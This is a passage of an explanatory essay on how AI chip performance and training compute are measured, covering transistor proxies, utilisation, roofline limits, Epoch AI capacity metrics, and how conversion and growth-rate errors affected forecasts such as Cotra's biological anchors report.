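Designers can also add silicon. The model assumes that GPUs stay about the same size, but Rubin joins two pieces of silicon (dies) in one package. Each die has about 168 billion transistors, 2.1 times as many as the H100, so the package has 4.2 times as many. Sun and colleagues suggested in 2019 that GPUs would move to multiple dies, because large dies are more likely to have defects. By adding dies, designers can keep raising the transistor count of a "chip" after transistors stop shrinking. The cost is likely to rise too, and Epoch AI argued that larger GPUs would not improve performance per dollar.

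### Process names and transistor size

Using process size instead of the transistor count introduces another proxy. The names of manufacturing processes once referred to a measured length on the chip, but they no longer do. Epoch AI calls process size "a made-up term" for something related to transistor size. Sun and colleagues limited part of their analysis to chips from one manufacturer, TSMC, because manufacturers measure process size differently.

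A process name can be far from the actual dimensions on the chip. Dally labels the H100's process 5 nm, but the chip has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, so each one, with its share of the wiring and empty space, takes up a square about 100 nm wide.

Process names such as "7 nm" don't give the right transistor density ratios between chips. If the names were lengths, going from the A100's 7 nm process to 5 nm would nearly double the number of transistors per square millimetre, but the actual increase was 50%. Going from the K20X's 28 nm to 5 nm would multiply the density by 31, but NVIDIA's largest chips ended up with only 11 times as many transistors.

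Epoch AI checked its use of process size against the smallest dimension of real transistors and found that the two had shrunk at similar rates. This supports using process size to fit past performance, though the researchers had few data points for the newest transistor design. Applying a physical limit to process size is harder to justify, because it is a number that companies put in product names, and the width of an atom only limits how thin the actual parts of a transistor can be.

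AMD lists a mix of 2 nm and 3 nm processes for the MI455X. In about a fifth of the model's runs, the assumed limit is above 2 nm, so a chip with that label would already have passed it. But the industry roadmap doesn't expect the half-pitch of the finest wires (half the distance from one wire to the next) to reach 8 nm until 2033. If the numbers in process names keep shrinking faster than the dimensions they once described, the model's date for the end of miniaturisation will be too early.

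### A density forecast four years later

A forecast published online in late 2021 used transistor density instead and was more optimistic. The forecaster argued that density had followed a straight line on a logarithmic chart for 50 years, despite many predictions that the trend would end, and that forecasters should expect it to continue unless they had a strong reason not to. He said density doubled every 2.5 years, but his total increase of over 30 million times in 50 years implies a doubling about every two years, so one of the figures is wrong. The industry roadmap at the time projected about a billion transistors per square millimetre in 2028, some 20 times the density of NVIDIA's chips in 2021. He thought that stacking layers of transistors could increase density much further.

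The author distinguished transistor density from speed. He cited the end of rising clock rates as evidence that a physical trend can stop abruptly. He compared two gaming GPUs released about nine years apart. The newer one had 9.4 times as many transistors but ran games only 5.4 times as fast, so speed had grown about three quarters as fast as the transistor count on a logarithmic scale. He expected AI performance to follow transistor counts at least as closely, because AI workloads are more regular than video games.

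His review four years later found that density growth had slowed. The densest chips had about 35% more transistors per square millimetre than Apple's M1 of 2020. *Impact of Technology on Computer Architecture* (Alameldeen and Shriraman, 2021) gives 35% as the historical increase for a single year. The M1 was ahead of the trend, and chips from TSMC's 2 nm process weren't out yet, so the comparison somewhat understates the growth. But the roadmap had also delayed its 8 nm half-pitch from 2028 to 2033, and the newest processes were expected to fit less than 20% more on-chip memory in the same area. TechInsights' *History of the Microprocessor, Part 3* also reports that density gains have slowed and that the cost of a transistor has barely fallen in recent years.

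AI performance grew so fast over the same four years that the author couldn't tell whether it had followed transistor scaling. He attributed much of the growth to chips that use many more of their transistors for matrix multiplication. His forecast overestimated density and, if anything, underestimated performance. A forecaster who had correctly predicted the slowdown in density and applied it directly to AI chips would have predicted their performance less accurately.

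The link he observed between transistor count and FP32 performance has lasted better. In 2021, he estimated that most GPUs delivered 500 to 1,000 FP32 FLOP/s per transistor, with no clear trend among the top models. The H100 delivers 840 and the MI455X 984, but Rubin delivers only 390.

A prediction about energy efficiency was similarly hard to score because it didn't specify a number format. A reader of the original forecast had given a 65% chance that standard AI chips would do ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and the forecast's author had said he was more pessimistic. His review estimated a 2.9-fold gain so far with the number format held fixed, on course for roughly eightfold by 2028. But by the time of the review, chips were doing more of their work on shorter numbers, which take less energy to process.

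## From peak FLOP/s to computation completed

A correct forecast of peak FLOP/s is still only a forecast of what chips could do. The usual estimate of what they actually do in a training run is

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

A second formula reaches the same total from the model and its data, without mentioning chips:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

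Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) counts one multiplication and one addition for each weight that a model applies to a token, so running the model takes 2 FLOP per weight per token. Training also works backward through the network to calculate how to change each weight. This takes about 4 more FLOP per weight per token, because each layer needs one round of multiplications to correct its own weights and another to pass the error to the layer before it.

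Epoch AI's guide to estimating training compute sets out both methods, and suggests assuming 30% utilisation for language models whose developers haven't published a figure. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose AI models also accept both, and call for an estimate that the provider judges accurate to within 30%. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP, and its provider then has extra duties.

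### Llama 3.1 405B, counted twice

Meta published enough about its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, to apply both formulas. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Training took 30.84 million H100-hours, equivalent to 16,384 chips running for 78 days. Meta reported utilisation of 38 to 43%, depending on the stage of training.

| Method | Calculation | Training compute (FLOP) |
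|---|---|---|
| Hardware, 40% utilisation | 16,384 chips × 9.89e14 FLOP/s × 0.40 × 6.78e6 seconds | 4.4e25 |
| Hardware, with 10% of the time lost | the same × 0.90 | 4.0e25 |
| Model and data | 6 × 4.05e11 parameters × 1.56e13 tokens | 3.8e25 |

The first estimate is 16% above the last, well within the Commission's margin. Lost time probably explains most of the gap, because Meta's utilisation figures describe speed only while training is under way. Meta counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day stretch and put useful training time at more than 90%. Allowing for 10% lost time reduces the difference to 4%.

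The check is only partly independent, because developers usually calculate utilisation by dividing the operations the model needs (essentially the second formula) by the operations the chips could have done in the same time. Meta's 40% therefore already depends on the parameter count, and the comparison mainly tests the chip-hours, the token count and the peak rating. It is still useful for catching a wrong rating, since using the H100's sparse rating would give 8.8e25 FLOP, more than twice the figure from the model and data.

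The factor of 6 leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones. By Epoch AI's formula, attention adds about 4% to the operations when Llama 3.1 405B trains on passages of 8,192 tokens, and about two thirds on passages of 131,072 tokens, the longest Meta used. Meta used the long passages only late in training, so the effect on the total is small, but an estimate for a model trained mostly on very long texts would need a correction.

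### Whose utilisation, and of which peak

A utilisation figure is hard to interpret without knowing which peak rating it is measured against. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, also from 2024, on H800s, a version of the H100 for export to China with slower links between chips but the same arithmetic speed. V3 applies only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters to each token, so the formula uses the smaller number. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the total is about 3.3e24 FLOP. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for this stage of training, which implies 35% of the chips' dense 16-bit peak. But DeepSeek did most of the multiplication in FP8, an 8-bit format, and the same run used only 17% of the dense 8-bit peak.

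An outsider who knew the chip-hours and the number format, and assumed 40% utilisation as for Llama, would estimate 7.6e24 FLOP, 2.3 times the actual figure. Using the sparse 8-bit rating would raise the estimate to 1.5e25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, although the model used only a third of that threshold.

Developers also disagree on which operations to count. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) reports that a large language model trained at about 60% of peak on average on Google's TPU v4 chips. This seems to refer to PaLM, a 2022 Google model with two published utilisation figures, 57.8% and 46.2%. To save memory, the chips discarded some intermediate results and calculated them again later. The 57.8% figure includes this repeated work. Only the 46.2% figure, which excludes it, is comparable with Meta's 38 to 43% or with an estimate from parameters and tokens.

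On that basis, well-run training of large language models from 2022 to 2024 achieved roughly 35 to 46% of the 16-bit peak. Developers of the largest models have published little on utilisation since, and for those models any error in the assumed utilisation causes a proportional error in the estimated total. Epoch AI puts the training of xAI's Grok 4 at about 5e26 FLOP. That would take 100,000 H100s 146 days at 40% utilisation and 195 days at 30%.

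### The roofline rule

Utilisation varies so much because arithmetic is only one of the things that can hold up a job. Peak performance is therefore itself a proxy. It stands for the speed of a job that always has its numbers ready. A simple rule takes memory into account:

achieved FLOP/s = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte moved)

The roofline model is named for its graph, which slopes upwards as operations per byte increase and then goes flat at the peak, like the outline of a roof. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, the flat part begins at about 295 operations per byte.

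Training is usually far beyond that point. For example, multiplying a batch of 8,192 tokens by a 16,384 × 16,384 weight matrix, which matches the width of Llama 3.1 405B, takes 2 × 8,192 × 16,384², or 4.4e12 FLOP. The chip moves about 1.07 billion bytes to read the weights and inputs and write the outputs, so it does 4,096 operations per byte. The arithmetic takes 4.4 milliseconds at the peak rate, and moving the data takes 0.3 milliseconds.

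Text generation is different because a model generates one token at a time, and the chip has to read all the weights again for each one. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 gigabytes, which an H100 reads in 4.8 milliseconds. The 16 billion operations for one token would take 0.016 milliseconds at the peak rate. The chip can therefore generate at most about 210 tokens per second for a single user, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Serving 32 users together reduces this idle time because the chip uses each weight 32 times per read.

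| On one H100, 16-bit | Training, 8,192 tokens at once | Writing for one user | Writing for 32 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per byte | 4,096 | 1 | 32 |
| Bandwidth × operations per byte (trillion FLOP/s) | 13,700 | 3.35 | 107 |
| Peak (trillion FLOP/s) | 989 | 989 | 989 |
| Ceiling on utilisation | 100% | 0.3% | 11% |

The last row gives upper limits that real jobs don't reach. Training runs stay far below 100% because chips wait for results from other chips and some steps between the large multiplications do few operations per byte. The generation figures leave out the KV cache, which is the data stored for each user's earlier text. The chip has to read a separate cache for each user, so adding users doesn't reduce the amount of cache data read per user.

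Epoch AI includes the cache in a model of a rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. For 100 users, reading the input takes about 100 ms of arithmetic and 1 ms of data movement, while writing the answers takes about 50 ms of arithmetic and 918 ms of data movement. A rack can overlap the two by reading one batch's input while it writes another's answers. Even then, data movement is the limit up to about 870 users, and arithmetic is the limit beyond that. With 25,000-token inputs, arithmetic becomes the limit at 130 users.

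An operator with enough users can keep the arithmetic units busy, so peak FLOP/s matters again. When memory bandwidth is the limit, a higher peak does very little. Epoch AI gives a GB300 rack a 50% higher 4-bit rating than a GB200 rack but the same memory bandwidth. On a job limited by that bandwidth, the newer rack's arithmetic units would be idle for longer, though its larger memory makes room for more users.

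Real jobs also fall short of a chip's peak memory bandwidth. When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs of a closely related version of Kimi, the best fit had chips reaching 65% of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of their peak bandwidth, plus a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. The bandwidth figure also absorbs time that chips spend exchanging data. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* treats such shortfalls as a sign that the software needs more work. A benchmark shows how far today's software falls short of the roofline estimate, which is the most a chip could do on a job.

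The difference between reading and writing also complicates estimates of training compute. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempted answers and learns from the ones that score well, so much of the run is spent generating text. Applying the 40% utilisation of runs like Llama's to all the chip-hours of such a run would probably overestimate the operations. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens doesn't fit either, because writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and the developer may discard the answer without training on it.

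### Tests where ratings and speeds diverge

In the best-known measured example, Jouppi and colleagues at Google compared the company's TPU v4 with Graphcore's IPU Bow in systems of similar size. The TPU v4 had only 1.10 times the peak FLOP/s, but it was 4.3 to 4.5 times faster on two standard training benchmarks, one for classifying images and one for processing language. The 1.10 ratio implies a peak of 250 trillion FLOP/s for Graphcore's chip, which is Graphcore's rating for the Bow's predecessor. Graphcore rated the Bow at 350 trillion. If the 4.3- to 4.5-fold results are for the Bow, the TPU v4 was that much faster despite having a lower peak.

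The same paper found the TPU v4 to be 1.2 to 1.7 times faster than NVIDIA's A100, even though the A100's dense 16-bit peak is 13% higher. The exact ratios may be unreliable, because Google was testing its own product and results on these benchmarks depend heavily on how much effort each company puts into its software. But the effect of software also supports the broader point that peak ratings leave out factors that affect actual speed.

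Peak ratings predict measured speed much better within one family of chips. Google rates the TPU v4 at 2.2 times the peak of the TPU v3, and Jouppi and colleagues measured it as 2.1 times as fast. Forecasters can therefore rely on peak FLOP/s far more when they extend one company's line of chips than when they compare companies.

A job's operation count can also be a poor guide to its running time. Barba Roque and Cruz (2026), in *FLOPs vs Real Work*, repeated a study by Asperti and colleagues on convolution layers, which process images by sliding a small grid of weights, the kernel, across them. In one experiment they enlarged the kernel and shrank the image so that the number of operations stayed the same. Running time still rose roughly with the square of the kernel's width, probably because a GPU can work on many parts of an image at once and a smaller image has fewer parts.

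Barba Roque and Cruz also found jumps that no simple formula would predict. One layer's time fell from 0.69 to 0.44 milliseconds when the image shrank to 16 pixels across, and from that size down it ran faster than a layer with less than half as many operations. In another experiment, layers whose number of output channels was a multiple of 4 ran 17 to 20% faster than layers with slightly more or fewer channels. They attributed the jumps to hardware limits, such as a cache filling up, and to NVIDIA's software switching between methods of calculation.

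Asperti and colleagues had proposed a corrected FLOP count that allows for the shape of the layer. On the newer GPU, its estimates came within about 5% of the measured times in one experiment but were far too low in most of the others. The reason isn't fully clear, because Asperti and colleagues didn't publish their timing code or the data behind their fit, and Barba Roque and Cruz had to guess at several settings in their replication.

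Their figures also allow a comparison of peak and measured speed, which they don't make. The original study used a laptop GPU with 1,024 cores running at up to 1.785 billion cycles per second, and the replication used an RTX 4090 gaming card with 16,384 cores running at up to 2.52 billion. At one multiply-add per core per cycle, the newer card's FP32 peak is 23 times higher, yet it ran the layers only about ten times faster. These were small jobs that took a few milliseconds at most, and the software differed, so the shortfall is weak evidence about a training run that keeps thousands of chips multiplying large matrices for months.

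### Chips sold this quarter and chips sold so far

Measures of the world's total computing capacity rest on the same ratings, and Epoch AI published two growth figures in late 2026 that are easy to confuse. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, adds up the rated computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter. Since 2024, that figure has grown about 2.5-fold per year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give roughly sixfold growth for 2023 and add that the signs of a further slowdown since then aren't statistically significant. They may reflect a lull between generations, since NVIDIA had recorded no sales of Rubin by the end of its quarter in July 2026, according to Epoch AI. (*Trends in AI Supercomputers* also reports a doubling every nine months, but for the performance of the leading individual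 machines.)

The other figure comes from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. It measures how many AI agents all the AI chips sold to date could serve, while the nine-month figure measures how many operations those chips could do. The next table compares these figures with two that Epoch AI gave in May 2026.

| What Epoch AI counts | Which chips | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Rated computing power | sold in each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times |
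| Peak 8-bit operations | all sold to date, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 2.6 times |
| Agents served at once | all sold to date, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 4.6 times |
| Computing power (May estimate) | growth trend in world capacity | 3.4 times |
| Memory bandwidth (May estimate) | growth trend in world capacity | 4.1 times |

Most of the gap between 2.5 and 4.6 comes from measuring agents instead of operations. The difference between quarterly sales and the total explains almost none of it, because the two grew at nearly the same pace in rated operations.

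*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which measures chips' capacity to run AI agents and accounts for memory and communication between chips. The Russian technology site iXBT describes the details in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The index estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when each has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process. A GB300 scores eight times as high as an H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory, but its dense 8-bit rating is only 2.5 times as high. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, including the GB300, therefore made up about 73% of the world's capacity for agents in mid-2026 but 50% of its peak operations.

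Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier, while the total grew 4.6-fold. Even if sales kept growing at that rate, growth in the total would fall towards 3.3-fold a year. For example, if the total was 1 unit in mid-2025 and 4.6 units a year later, sales over the year added 3.6 units. If the next year's sales add 3.3 times as much, or 11.9 units, the total will reach 16.5, which is 3.6 times the 2026 level. Epoch AI expects sales growth to slow, partly because Rubin chips score only about 2.2 times as high as the GB300 on its index. Extending the 4.6-fold rate for several years would therefore be inconsistent with the sales data.

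Epoch AI's 90% range for the year's growth, 4.2 to 5.1, reflects uncertainty about how many chips of each kind companies sold, but not about the assumptions behind the index. When Epoch AI tested the index with a newer model, Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput. If every chip fell short by the same proportion, the growth figure wouldn't change. But if the H200 came closer to its predicted throughput, perhaps because its software has had longer to mature, the GB300's eightfold advantage would be too large and the growth figure of 4.6 would be too high.

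### One simple unit or several detailed ones

A proposal published online in 2026 argues for abandoning any single measure of computing power, on the grounds that FLOP/s and bandwidth are theoretical ceilings that are becoming harder to compare as chip designs diverge. It argues that these measures also miss improvements in how companies design and operate chips. One of its examples is using different sets of chips to read input and write answers, each suited to its task, which raises utilisation without changing any chip's rating. The proposal would replace the single trend line with a separate model for each type of chip, tracking its bottlenecks from design through manufacturing to use.

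Epoch AI's own data contain an example of the problem it worries about. Epoch AI lists chip sales in H100-equivalents based on 8-bit ratings, which count a TPU v4 as 0.14 H100s and an A100 as 0.32. The A100 thus appears more than twice as powerful as the TPU v4, although the TPU v4 was 1.2 to 1.7 times faster in Google's tests. The A100's rating is higher because it doubles its speed on 8-bit numbers, which the TPU v4 doesn't do, but most training at the time used 16 bits. For 16-bit training, H100-equivalents undervalue the TPU v4 relative to the A100 by a factor of about three or four. The TPU v4 accounted for about a seventh of the H100-equivalents that Epoch AI lists for the first quarter of 2023, so the distortion was noticeable then. It has shrunk as newer chips have come to dominate the total.

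Bandwidth totals can also miss some chips. Epoch AI calculates the world's total memory bandwidth by multiplying chip sales by the speed of each chip's high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor. Groq's chips rely on fast on-chip memory instead, so they add nothing to the total.

The case for one simple unit is that more detailed measures need more assumptions and give conflicting results. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, has started to measure how many coding agents a system can serve. NVIDIA reports, based on those results, that a GB300 system serves up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as an H200. A GB300 also draws more power than an H200, so its advantage per chip should be even larger, but it is only eight times in Epoch AI's index. NVIDIA's figure is a best case at one required response speed. NVIDIA also tuned the GB300 system itself, while Artificial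 Analysis set up the H200, so the comparison includes a difference in tuning effort that nobody has measured.

The amount of text per request makes an even larger difference. In its May estimate, Epoch AI calculated that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce 20 billion tokens per second for users who send 8,000 tokens at a time, but only 500 million for users who send 128,000. That is a 40-fold difference at the same peak FLOP/s. A forecast in agents or tokens therefore depends on how people will use AI, and it will need revising whenever models or habits change. By contrast, anyone can recalculate a total of rated FLOP/s from public specifications.

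In the discussion of the proposal, one researcher suggested that a better single unit would measure, in bits, how much uncertainty about the result each operation removes. A chip's hardware would set an upper limit, and a job's data would determine how much of that limit the job used. This would put different number formats and even analogue chips on one scale. But no one publishes such figures for the chips on sale, and how much of the limit a job used would be as hard to observe from outside as utilisation is now. The same researcher warned that covering every type of chip in both breadth and depth would quickly use up the proposers' resources.

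The simple unit is good enough for forecasts of training compute. Large training runs are close to being limited by arithmetic speed rather than memory bandwidth, and reported utilisation varies by much less than a factor of two once the number format is fixed. Forecasts of how many agents the world can run need a second measure that includes memory. Over the past year that measure grew 4.6-fold (2.2 doublings), while the simple unit grew 2.6-fold (1.4 doublings), missing more than a third of the doublings. Separate models for each type of chip would be worth the effort once designs like Groq's make up a substantial share of sales. In mid-2026, Blackwell and Google's TPU v7, which both use conventional high-bandwidth memory, together provided about 87% of the agent capacity that Epoch AI counted.

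## How a conversion error moves a forecast date

Sparse ratings, mismatched number formats and transistor counts all multiply an estimate of computation by some factor, but readers of a forecast usually care about its date. Suppose a future AI system will take R FLOP to train, developers can afford C FLOP today, and the amount they can afford doubles every T years. They will be able to afford the system after

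T × log₂(R / C) years

If a forecaster enters k × C instead of C, the forecast date moves earlier by T × log₂(k), so each factor of two in the error shifts the date by one doubling time. Overstating C makes the date too early, and understating it makes the date too late. Errors in R have the opposite effect.

| Mistake about supply | Factor | Doublings | Shift if T = 0.75 years | Shift if T = 2.5 years | Forecast date is |
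|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse rating taken as dense | 2 | 1.0 | 9 months | 2.5 years | too early |
| Trillions of FLOP/s read as quadrillions | 1,000 | 10.0 | 7.5 years | 25 years | too early |
| H100's transistor count entered as FLOP/s | 12,000 | 13.6 | 10 years | 34 years | too late |

These are level errors, which multiply the supply by the same factor in every year. With steady growth, they move the forecast date by the same amount whether it is five years away or fifty. The shift is smaller when computation grows faster, because growth makes up the missing factor sooner.

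A level error cancels if the requirement contains it too, since kR / kC equals R / C. For example, a forecaster might overstate a past training run by using sparse ratings, assume the next system needs 100 times as much computation, and then measure future chips by their sparse ratings as well. The overstatement would not change the forecast date. For the same reason, using sparse ratings did not distort Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's growth rate. But a requirement based on the brain, or on a model's parameters and training tokens, doesn't come from chip ratings, so an error in the supply does not cancel.

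A growth-rate error moves a forecast date more when computation has further to grow. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, which take 25 years if computation doubles every 2.5 years and 35 years if it doubles every 3.5, a difference of ten years. For a millionfold increase, the difference is 20 years.

Growth rates are also easy to mix up. *On AI and Compute* cites an estimate that the computation used in the largest AI projects was doubling every 3.5 months, while the computation a dollar could buy was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly. Higher spending explained most of the difference. A thousandfold increase takes about three years at the first rate and 12 to 35 years at the second. Someone who attributed the whole trend to better chips would expect it to continue even after spending stopped growing.

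### The biological anchors report

The best-known forecast of this form came from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when developers could afford to train "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning a model whose effects would be at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. She had no direct way to know how much computation that would take, so she used the human brain as a guide. Epoch AI summarises her six hypotheses, or anchors:

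| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: what a brain computes from birth to age 32 | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1e32 | 15% |
| Genome: as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 1e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1e37 | 20% |
| Evolution: what all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |

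The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are much too low. The "horizon" is how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether a change to it was an improvement. It ranges from one second to many years, and Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty.

For the neural network anchors, she uses this formula:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

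A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra estimates that the model would use about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central estimate for the brain. Judging by existing networks, such a model would have about 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The number of data points needed to train it grows with the number of parameters. The medium-horizon median of 3e34 FLOP corresponds to about 1e14 data points of eight subjective hours each (1e16 × 3e4 × 1e14).

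All of this assumes the algorithms of 2020. The supply side is the product of FLOP per dollar, dollars spent on the largest training run, and a factor for better algorithms. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, spending would double every two years from 2025, and the computation needed for a given result would halve every 2 to 3.5 years. If we use 2.5 years for the last of these, the rates add up to 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.3 doublings per year, or one every 0.77 years. The two doubling times in the table of mistakes therefore roughly match her assumptions for all three factors combined and for hardware prices alone.

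Cotra started from about 4e17 FLOP per dollar and a $1 billion training run in 2025, or 4e26 FLOP. The medium-horizon requirement is 26 doublings above that, which would take 20 years at the combined rate. But she capped spending at 1% of the largest country's GDP. On her figures, spending reaches the cap in the early 2040s and growth slows, which moves the date to about 2047. With all the anchors included, the median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. The probability that developers could afford the computation was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

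### Hardware figures in the report

A hardware proxy could enter this calculation through the FLOP per dollar, which depends on a chip, its price and its utilisation. Cotra used NVIDIA's V100, cloud rental prices and a utilisation of one third. Using the V100's peak rating without adjusting for utilisation would have tripled the estimated supply of computation and made the forecast date 1.2 years too early at her combined rate, or four years too early at the rate for prices alone.

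Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* recounts that she revised all three inputs in 2022. Her new estimates were that the A100 was two to three times as powerful as the V100, that large companies paid a half to a third of the rental price, and that utilisation had risen to around 50%. Together these raise FLOP per dollar by a factor of 6 to 14, which brings the date forward by two to three years at the combined rate. The factor for the A100 matches its dense rating, while its sparse rating would have given a factor of five. The utilisation figure was a little generous, but using 50% instead of a more typical 40% moves the date by only three months.

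These were errors of assumption, though they shift the date just as a unit error would. Cotra used the right quantity and unit but set the value too low. She also moved her overall median from 2050 to 2040 that year, partly because of hardware. She had also decided that AI able to automate AI research would be enough, which is a lower bar than automating science in general.

A proxy is more tempting for the growth rate of FLOP per dollar. Cotra cited Moore's law as a trend of doubling every one to two years that had described growth well until the mid-2000s. Growth was slower from 2008 to 2018, with a doubling every three to four years, so she chose 2.5 years as a compromise between the two periods.

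More efficient transistors account for a small part of the gain in the detailed version of her forecast. *Transformative AI and Compute* reports her view that FLOP per dollar could improve 144-fold in about 20 years. More efficient transistors contribute a factor of 3, chip designs suited to AI a factor of 6, and cheaper production and sales three further factors of 2. A 144-fold gain in 20 years is a doubling every 2.8 years. A forecaster who counted only the transistors' share would get a doubling every 12.6 years, and would predict that a thousandfold gap takes 126 years to close instead of 28.

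*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objected that even the 2.5-year halving time was too optimistic. It cited an estimate of 3.5 years for the previous decade, along with a slowdown in the TOP500 supercomputers, and gave about an 80% chance that her hardware milestones were too optimistic. One reply was that the relevant price was that of computation for large AI training runs, which could fall faster because of specialised chips, better networking and shorter number formats. The reply was right about which price to use, and the TOP500's 64-bit scores are a poor guide to it.

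The same difficulty arose in a 2022 forecasting tournament, whose organisers asked superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, about the retail price of computation on a widely used processor. Their answers imply that this price halves every 4.1 years. Hadshar explains that the question left out bulk discounts and efficiency gains specific to machine learning, both of which Cotra had counted, so the two halving times measure slightly different things.

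Putting the superforecasters' inputs into Cotra's model moves its median to about 2090. Much of the shift comes from their expectation that prices would fall more slowly, but the largest part comes from spending, which they expected to double every 8.4 years. They forecast that the most expensive training run of 2024 would cost $35 million, a figure that was already too low by 2023. Both forecasts of FLOP per dollar were also too low by then, though Cotra's revised one was closer. So far, the hardware forecast has been too cautious, contrary to what the critic expected.

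### What was wrong with the inputs

The 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* asks why Cotra's report, whose premises were mostly sound, gave a date that now looks about 20 years too late. It relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data to check a 2023 model by Tom Davidson that built on Cotra's. Crox found that effective compute, or computation adjusted for better algorithms, had grown 10.7-fold per year, because developers used 3.6 times as much computation each year and each operation achieved three times as much. Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and on FLOP per dollar, but they had badly underestimated algorithmic progress, at 30% per year instead of 200%. They had also left out the growing length of training runs, which mattered less.

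According to the post, the two forecasters expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold per year, which is also the post's figure for the actual growth in computation alone. Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025 imply growth of only about 2.5-fold per year. Algorithmic progress accounts for between 57 and 77% of the missing doublings, depending on which figure is right.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on OpenAI's study of image classifiers, which implied that the computation needed halved every 16 months. She then slowed the pace, reasoning that researchers could improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on something as broad as transformative AI. Later research suggested that progress is instead faster at the frontier than on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the improvements. The main problem, though, was that even the unadjusted rate was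 only 68% per year. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

This growth-rate error soon exceeds any likely mistake with units. A forecast that assumes 1.3-fold growth per year instead of threefold is too low by a factor of about 4,300 after ten years. After a little more than 11 years, the shortfall passes 12,400, the factor lost by entering an H100's transistor count as its FLOP/s. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, the model's date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

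None of these reviews found that Cotra had confused one unit with another. Readers can find a unit error by checking a specification sheet as soon as a forecast is published, but nobody in 2020 could have looked up the rate of algorithmic progress over the next five years, so the remedy for an error like Cotra's is a wider range. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* criticised her for using single values for prices, spending and algorithms, which left their uncertainty out of the final probabilities. Its author expected a corrected distribution to be wider and later, but a reader pointed out that widening it also raises the probability of early dates. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes a similar criticism by Marius Hobbhahn and notes that Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

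One criticism does involve a hardware figure used as a stand-in. To judge how much less efficient AI models were than brains, Cotra looked at how other technologies compare with their natural counterparts. David Schneider-Joseph, quoted in *Open Thread 422*, lists dialysis machines and kidneys, solar panels and leaves, and the FLOP per watt of a V100 among her reference points. He objects that most of them had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later. The objection applies to the V100 in a slightly different form, because its FLOP per watt is evidence about chips, while the question was how many FLOP a learning algorithm needs. The effect on the forecast date is hard to work out because Schneider-Joseph quotes an inefficiency of about 300 times, while Cotra's final estimate for the model was only ten times her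 figure for the brain.

### How much the brain computes

That figure came from research by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he considered four methods of estimation and consulted more than 30 experts. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, he thought it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, and he put the chance that it takes more than 1e21 FLOP/s at under 10%. Both estimates assume the right software, which may be very hard to write.

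Numbers like these can be derived from a simple count of signals. The brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, and by the figures Cotra takes from Carlsmith, each passes on a signal about 0.1 to 2 times per second, for a total of 1e13 to 2e15 events per second. The upper end is therefore 2e15 FLOP/s at one FLOP per event, or 2e17 at 100 FLOP per event. Reaching 1e20 takes at least 50,000 FLOP per event, which would make sense only if a lot of chemistry inside the cells matters to thought and software has no shortcut for it. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates are much higher for simulations that copy the brain's physics, which is a different goal from matching its abilities.

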